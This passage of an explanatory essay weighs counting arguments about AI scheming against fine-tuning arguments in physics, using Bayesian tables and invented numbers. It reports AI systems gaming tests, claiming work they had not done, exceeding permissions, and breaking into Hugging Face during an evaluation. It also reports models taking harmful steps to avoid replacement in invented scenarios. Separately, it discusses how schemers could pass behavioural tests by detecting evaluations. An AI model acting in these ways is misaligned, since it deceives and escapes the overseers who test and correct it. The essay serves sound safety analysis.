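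The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. Despite high early hopes, it has detected no supersymmetric particles (Constantin, 2025, *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?*). *Perspectives and Questions* (2025) reports that no laboratory experiment has found a direct sign of physics beyond the current theory. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026) describes the simplest natural explanations as "unconfirmed and severely constrained" and says that naturalness has lost authority. It also argues that Weinberg's success with the cosmological constant gives good reason to explore a similar explanation of the Higgs mass.

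The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, one of the best-known critics of naturalness, argued in her 2018 book *Lost in Math* that it is an aesthetic preference. We can call a number improbable only if we have a probability distribution for it, and nobody can measure one for the constants of nature, because we observe only one set of them. On her view, the Higgs mass was never a good reason to expect new particles at the LHC.

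Defenders reply that the expectation was too specific. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) calls it "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". It says that physicists start to feel uneasy about the cancellation at a mass of roughly 1,000 GeV, but that they may need to reach a million GeV, far beyond the LHC's range, to be sure that it would not occur in nature. Using the higher threshold makes naturalness easier to believe but much less useful, since by the rough estimate above it would permit a coincidence of one in 2.6 million.

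*Prospects for supersymmetry at high luminosity LHC* (2025) offers another defence, which replaces the measure. It weights possibilities by how common they should be among the solutions of string theory, and finds that the partner particles probably lie beyond the present search limits. This change of measure will be more credible if the particles are found. Peskin's *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (2025) relies less on probability. For him the problem is that physicists cannot explain what the Higgs boson is, and the lack of new particles does not solve it.

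Naturalness has had successes too. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the charm quark's mass shortly before experiments found the particle. But the cosmological constant already gave reason to doubt naturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that naturalness suggests values for both that constant and the Higgs mass that are radically different from those observed.

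Bernoulli and the particle physicists argued that an apparent coincidence must have a cause. Bernoulli had a stronger case because he could compare several orbits and knew the full range of angles they could make, whereas the particle physicists had a single number and knew of no process that sets it.

### Reasoning from a rare outcome and towards a common one

In a fine-tuning argument, we reject chance because another explanation would make the outcome much more probable. Fumagalli points out that this requires only a large difference between the two probabilities, not their exact values. Bernoulli reasoned the same way about the planets.

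People who count goals instead assume something like chance and predict the common outcome, which is a dangerous goal. An astronomer who had kept Bernoulli's chance model could similarly have predicted that the next planet's orbit would be tilted more than 6°54′ from the Earth's. The model treats all angles as equally likely, so a smaller tilt has only one chance in 13. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and its orbit is tilted by less than one degree. Neptune, discovered in 1846, has an orbit tilted by less than two. The six planets already known had given good reason to abandon the model. Counting functions similarly led people to expect large neural networks to overfit.

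If we knew that trained systems reliably had safe goals, that would count heavily against the chance model of training. But we can observe only their behaviour. Suppose that 1% of systems have safe goals under the chance model, while 90% do under a rival model in which training steers towards safe goals. Suppose also that systems with safe goals always behave well. If someone starts out 90% confident in the chance model and then sees systems behave well in tests, how much their confidence should change depends on how often systems with dangerous goals also behave well.

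| How often dangerous systems behave well in tests | Confidence in the chance model after one good result | After ten independent good results |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | Almost 0% |
| Half the time | 83% | 1.6% |
| 90% of the time | 89% | 78% |
| Always | 90% | 90% |

These figures are invented, but the last row illustrates an argument about perfect schemers. If dangerous goals predict the same good behaviour as safe ones, observing good behaviour does not change the chance model's estimate. The column for ten results is also optimistic, because systems trained by similar methods on similar data are not independent tests. Developers also retrain or hold back systems that behave badly, so the public sees a selected sample, much as Weinberg's observers see only universes that contain galaxies.

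Less capable systems might therefore be more informative. A system that had an arbitrary goal but lacked the skill or awareness to hide it should pursue it openly, which would put it near the top of the table. If arbitrary goals were common, we might expect to have seen many strange ones in earlier models. Someone who believes the counting argument can answer that those models did not have lasting goals, and that the count applies only to models that do. That is possible, but then those earlier models don't support the argument either.

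### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The most advanced AI systems of 2025 and 2026 did not reliably behave well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

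Developers describe milder failures in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Cards from these two years report models that wrote code to pass a test without solving the problem, claimed to have finished work they had not done, or went beyond their permissions to complete a task.

If goals were close to random draws from a vast space, we would expect more variety in the reported failures. One agent might divert computing power to a project unrelated to its assignment, and another trained the same way might pursue something else entirely. Many of the reported failures instead look like distortions of what developers trained the models to do, which is to finish tasks and score well. Such clustering would be surprising under a chance model, as the planets' alignment was for Bernoulli, and it suggests that training strongly influences how systems go wrong.

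This evidence calls for caution because testers mostly give models tasks that have scores, so they are more likely to notice cheating on a score than an interest in something unrelated. Some system cards also describe invented scenarios in which models took harmful steps to avoid being replaced. That behaviour is harder to explain as a distorted task, although the models could have picked it up from human stories about AI, or have been trying to protect an assignment that the scenario gave them.

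A distorted version of the trained task is not necessarily safe either, since the Hugging Face agents broke into a real company's systems. One predictable tendency, treating the score as what matters, was enough to create that danger when the agents were capable and their restrictions failed, whether or not most possible goals are dangerous. Anyone who worries about that tendency can argue from what training rewards, without counting possible goals.

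The incident is weaker evidence about schemers. An AI that wants a high score for its own sake has a reason to study the scorer, and so does one that wants the score to gain power later. The break-in seems a poor move for a competent schemer, because it drew attention and gave developers a reason to tighten their controls. It is therefore some evidence that those agents were not skilled and patient schemers, but we can infer little from it about agents that did nothing suspicious.

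Observed failures generally come only from systems that somebody caught, and a successful schemer would be recorded as a system that passed. Researchers can try to measure how reliable a passing result is by training a model to hide a goal and checking whether their tests expose it. Passing means little if the tests miss the planted goal. Detecting it is encouraging, but a goal that nobody planted might be harder to find.

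## A worked check of one goal-counting argument

In an invented example, a company trains an AI system that could end up with any one of 1,048,576 goals. People could live safely with 1,000 of them, and the other 1,047,576 would be dangerous in a system capable enough to act on them. Someone concludes from these numbers that the system will almost certainly be dangerous.

### A thousand acceptable goals in a million

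If every goal has equal weight, the acceptable ones make up 1,000/1,048,576 of the total, or about 0.095%, which is odds of about 1 to 1,048. This share is at least well defined, because the list is finite.

The equal weights are harder to defend, because they depend on what counts as one goal. Suppose the dangerous goals come in families of 1,000 near-copies, such as wanting paperclips of slightly different lengths. If each family counts once, there are about 1,048 dangerous entries and 1,000 acceptable ones, and the acceptable share rises to 49%. But if the acceptable goals are all near-copies too, they also count once, and the share falls back to about 0.095%.

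The argument also leaves out how the system gets its goal. A random-number generator that picked a line from the list would justify equal weights, but training does not work like that. So let each acceptable goal be R times as likely as each dangerous one. The odds of an acceptable goal are then

1,000 × R to 1,047,576

| R | Total weights, acceptable to dangerous | Odds of an acceptable goal | Acceptable share |
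|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1,047,576 | 1 to 1,048 | 0.095% |
| 100 | 100,000 to 1,047,576 | 1 to 10.5 | 8.7% |
| 1,048 | 1,048,000 to 1,047,576 | About 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 to 1,047,576 | 9.5 to 1 | 90.5% |

The conclusion reverses between R = 100 and R = 10,000. Training can favour a minority by more than that: in the addition experiment, it found functions that made up about one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> of those that fitted the data. But that experiment did not involve goals, and training might favour dangerous goals instead. If each dangerous goal were 100 times as likely as each acceptable one, the odds would worsen to about 1 to 105,000.

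### The margin compared with a gas

An even chance of an acceptable goal requires R to be about 1,048. The corresponding density ratio, which compares the new weights with equal ones, is only about 524. (The weights still have to add up to one, so the dangerous goals lose half of theirs.)

In the gas of a million molecules, visibly uneven arrangements make up 5 × 10<sup>−89</sup> of all arrangements under the usual measure. To give them a 50% chance, another measure would have to give some of them at least 10<sup>88</sup> times their usual weight. That factor is more than 10<sup>85</sup> times as large as the one for the goals.

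How easily such a ratio could arise also matters. A slight pull on every molecule would overcome even the gas's margin, but no such pull acts in an ordinary box. Training is a deliberate pull on whatever in a network affects its score. If training repeatedly halved the number of dangerous goals still possible, as in Carlsmith's illustration, ten halvings would make the odds in this example roughly even.

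### When good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose nobody knows R, but the company can test the finished system. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a passed test:

odds after = odds before × (chance of passing with an acceptable goal ÷ chance of passing with a dangerous goal)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Now suppose that every dangerous goal leads a capable system to behave well in training, so that it can pursue the goal later, and that the system never slips. Systems with acceptable goals always behave well too. Both chances are then one, and so is the likelihood ratio:

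1/1,048 × 1/1 = 1/1,048

For perfect schemers, the odds depend only on the prior, so even a million passed tests would not change them. Someone who started with R = 10,000 would also keep their odds of 9.5 to 1.

Evan Hubinger starts from the same point in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. If a schemer and a well-meaning system behave identically in training, he says, the inductive biases of training determine which one we get. He gives the example of a network trained to sort shapes when one shape is always blue and the other always red. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the data equally well, but when researchers swap the colours, they find that the network has learned to sort by colour. So a likelihood ratio of one during training doesn't make the two outcomes equally probable. Researchers need other evidence to tell which one they got, such as the result of the colour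 swap, and a schemer would try to keep them from getting that kind of evidence.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general result that if two hypotheses about a system give the same probability to every set of data an evaluation could produce, no rule based on those data can tell them apart. A system that can detect signs of an evaluation may therefore comply during it and behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when its input openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the input only implied the same purpose. Because he built the model to do this, the demonstration shows that such systems are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

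Santos-Grueiro's argument still leaves a use for behavioural tests, which can expose particular failures and bound how often a system fails under the conditions tested. But he argues that evaluators need information beyond the system's inputs and outputs to learn more about its goals.

One possible source of evidence is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. A forum writer lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming in somewhat more capable systems from about 25% to about 15%, partly because such models had not produced scheming reasoning in ordinary training. If we treat that change as the effect of a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio is about 1.9. In the invented example, evidence of that strength would improve the odds only from 1:1,048 to about 1:555.

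A researcher who had studied an OpenAI model disagreed. That model had reasoned at length about how it would be graded, and its reasoning had become harder to read as training went on. The writer replied that the researcher's examples came from tasks that pressured the model to break rules. The likelihood ratio depends on whether a schemer would have to reveal its plans in writing, and it gets closer to one as the reasoning becomes less readable.

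### Goals that form before a system can scheme

The calculation changes if a system acquires its goal before it can plan to hide that goal. At that stage, a dangerous goal would sometimes lead to visibly worse behaviour, and training could correct it. Carlsmith counts this as one of the main reasons for hope. Until a system understands that it is in training, training penalises any goal that makes the system give up reward now for something later.

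Suppose each early round of training rules out half of the remaining dangerous goals and none of the acceptable ones. Once the system learns to hide its goal, the odds of a dangerous goal stop changing.

| Rounds before the system can hide its goal | Dangerous goals left | Acceptable share from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,047,576 | 0.095% |
| 5 | 32,737 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 49% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9% |

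In *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that a schemer needs a goal, concern for the distant future, an understanding of what its developers want and awareness that it is in training, and that real training is likely to develop these in an order that works against scheming. Models learn from an enormous amount of text before developers train them to carry out tasks, so they should already understand instructions and ethics when they begin to form goals. The easiest goal for training to give them is then the one they already understand, which is to do what the developers want.

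A model that misunderstands what the developers want is not necessarily a schemer. If its goal is to follow their instructions as it mistakenly understands them, it has no reason to deceive them. Its mistakes will show up as poor performance, and training can correct them. Wheaton thinks goals about the distant future would come later, if at all, because each update improves performance only on the current batch of examples.

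Carlsmith is less confident that developers can rely on this early period. They may not know when it ends, and a model trained on a large part of the internet may be close to understanding its situation from the start. The early tasks may also fail to expose some dangerous goals, such as a desire for power, which could help with many tasks. If 10,000 of the dangerous goals in the example never led to worse behaviour on the early tasks, no number of rounds could raise the acceptable share above 9.1%. Developers could add tasks that penalise seeking power, but they would also have to think of the other goals that the early tasks miss.

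Carlsmith also worries that, after the early period, turning a system into a schemer might be the easiest way to raise its reward if its goal is still imperfect when it becomes aware of training. Wheaton replies that training works by tiny steps, and that making a short-sighted goal slightly more far-sighted would not yet make scheming worthwhile, so training would not reward any step for leading in that direction. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously, but he compares it to the claim that eyes could not evolve, which also seemed convincing to people who could not see the useful intermediate stages.

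Researchers could test part of this dispute by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking whether it recognises tests before or after it starts pursuing goals consistently. Good behaviour by copies that don't yet recognise tests would be better evidence about their goals, because a model that doesn't know it is in training cannot choose to behave well because of that knowledge.

### Making an acceptable goal harder to specify

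There are 1,048,576 possible goals, or 2<sup>20</sup>, so twenty yes-or-no answers, or bits, are enough to pick out one. About 1 in 2<sup>10</sup> of these goals is acceptable (1,000 in 1,048,576), so it takes about ten bits to narrow the choice to the acceptable ones. A critic could say that ten bits are far too few to describe any goal people would accept.

If k answers have to be right, equal weights give acceptable goals a share of 2<sup>−k</sup>. An even chance then requires a density ratio of 2<sup>k−1</sup>, which doubles with each extra answer. But if training gets each answer right with probability q, independently of the others, the acceptable share is q<sup>k</sup> and training supplies a density ratio of

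q<sup>k</sup> ÷ 2<sup>−k</sup> = (2q)<sup>k</sup>

This also grows exponentially if q is above one half. The next table assumes training gets each answer right 99% of the time, except in the last column.

| Answers that must be right | Density ratio needed for an even chance | Density ratio supplied | Acceptable share | Accuracy needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 926 | 90% | 93.3% |
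| 100 | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10<sup>300</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>296</sup> | 0.004% | 99.93% |

The number of possible goals therefore matters less than the error rate. Ten times as many answers require about a tenth as many errors per answer, which is demanding but far from impossible, even though 10<sup>300</sup> makes it seem so. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Mark Xu. Before Carlsmith introduces himself, a stranger should think it very unlikely that his name is Joseph Carlsmith, because most people have other names. His saying so is enough evidence to overcome that low initial probability. A longer name would be even less likely at first, but hearing it would also rule out more alternatives.

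As with the 100 features of a safe goal in the earlier example, the answers may not be independent. If Wheaton is right that a model only has to direct its behaviour towards a concept it already has, one change could determine a thousand answers at once. That would help only if that concept were the right one, and the model might aim at what its graders approve of instead of what its users want.

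### Four arguments and the evidence they lack

The strict counting argument has the same gaps as the invented example. The hazy argument avoids some of them by claiming less.

| Check | Gas in a box | Universe fine-tuned for life | Strict counting argument | Hazy counting argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the measure | Good: molecular motion preserves it | Weak: limits come from current theory | None for equal weights | None: "many ways" has no exact measure |
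| Process follows the measure | Well supported for ordinary gases, not proved | Unknown | Doubtful for SGD | Left open |
| Finite total | Yes | Only with a limit or an uneven weighting | Yes for parameter settings, no for equally weighted possible goals | Not needed for a rough judgement |
| Holds under other measures | Yes, over an enormous range | Often not | Not shown | Some weight may survive, but the amount is unclear |
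| Actual probabilities | Repeated observations | No observed sample of universes | Not measured for goals | Not measured for goals |
| Past record | Excellent | Mixed for related arguments in physics | Wrong about overfitting, untested on schemers | Too vague to score |

Fine-tuning arguments would benefit most from a tested theory of how constants get their values. If the theory supplied a distribution, it would settle the measure, the process and the total. It could also build a better track record by predicting things nobody had yet measured, as Weinberg's argument did.

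The strict argument needs estimates of how often training produces schemers from different random starts. Those estimates would replace the equal weights, and repeating them with other network designs and training data would show how much the result depends on the method. If a quarter of runs produced schemers, there would be a 99.7% chance of at least one in twenty independent runs. But researchers would also have to recognise it, and if their methods caught only one schemer in ten, they would have a 60% chance of finding none in those twenty runs. Tests with planted goals can help measure that detection rate.

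Defenders of the hazy argument could make it more precise by naming a probability and saying which observations would raise or lower it. They could also collect other cases in which a trained system had "many ways" to fail, and check how often the system failed in one of those ways. The list would include overfitting and the system that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. It would be useful only if people chose the cases before knowing the results, since they would otherwise tend to pick the failures they remember.

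### The optimist's inference

Under the assumption about perfect schemers, good behaviour in training neither raises nor lowers the odds of a good goal. It therefore can't support the opposite inference, made by some optimists, that a system that behaves well in training probably has good goals. An optimist who starts with R = 10,000 ends up 90.5% confident because of that ratio, and has to defend the ratio with evidence about training.

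Belrose and Pope make a more careful argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought natural selection could not make frogs aim at flies rather than at small black dots, since a frog that snaps at either catches the same food. They answer that a frog has no precise inner goal for evolution to get right. They say evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce AI systems that do the same.

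That argument also relies on a measure, because "likely to meet" gives some situations more weight than others. Suppose a system behaves well in a million test conversations chosen at random from those it will have in use. We can be 95% confident that it will misbehave in fewer than about three conversations in a million. The total is finite and the measure has a clear justification, so the optimist's argument is stronger in these respects than one that counts goals.

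But the process that produces the situations can change. Developers give systems new tools and permissions, and a system with a hidden goal may look for opportunities that its testers never offered. Suppose chances to take power make up one in a billion test conversations but one in a thousand situations in deployment. The density ratio for those situations is then a million. Multiplying the limit of three in a million by that ratio gives 300%, which rules nothing out. If the tests contain no such chances, the ratio is infinite.

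The optimist has real evidence about what training favours. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that a network's performance on familiar data is an excellent predictor of its performance on new data, even when the new data look fairly different. They also point out that deep learning would have little economic value if it did not usually generalise as people want. This is good reason to expect competent behaviour on ordinary tasks. But the networks in Miller's experiments had no goals that would lead them to behave differently after the test.

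The record is also mixed. AI systems are useful to many people, but some of the most capable ones broke rules in 2025 and 2026. To repair the inference, an optimist would need cases in which good and dangerous goals lead to different actions and the system cannot tell that it is being tested. Evidence from inside the network could also help, if the method used to find it had already exposed goals that researchers planted.
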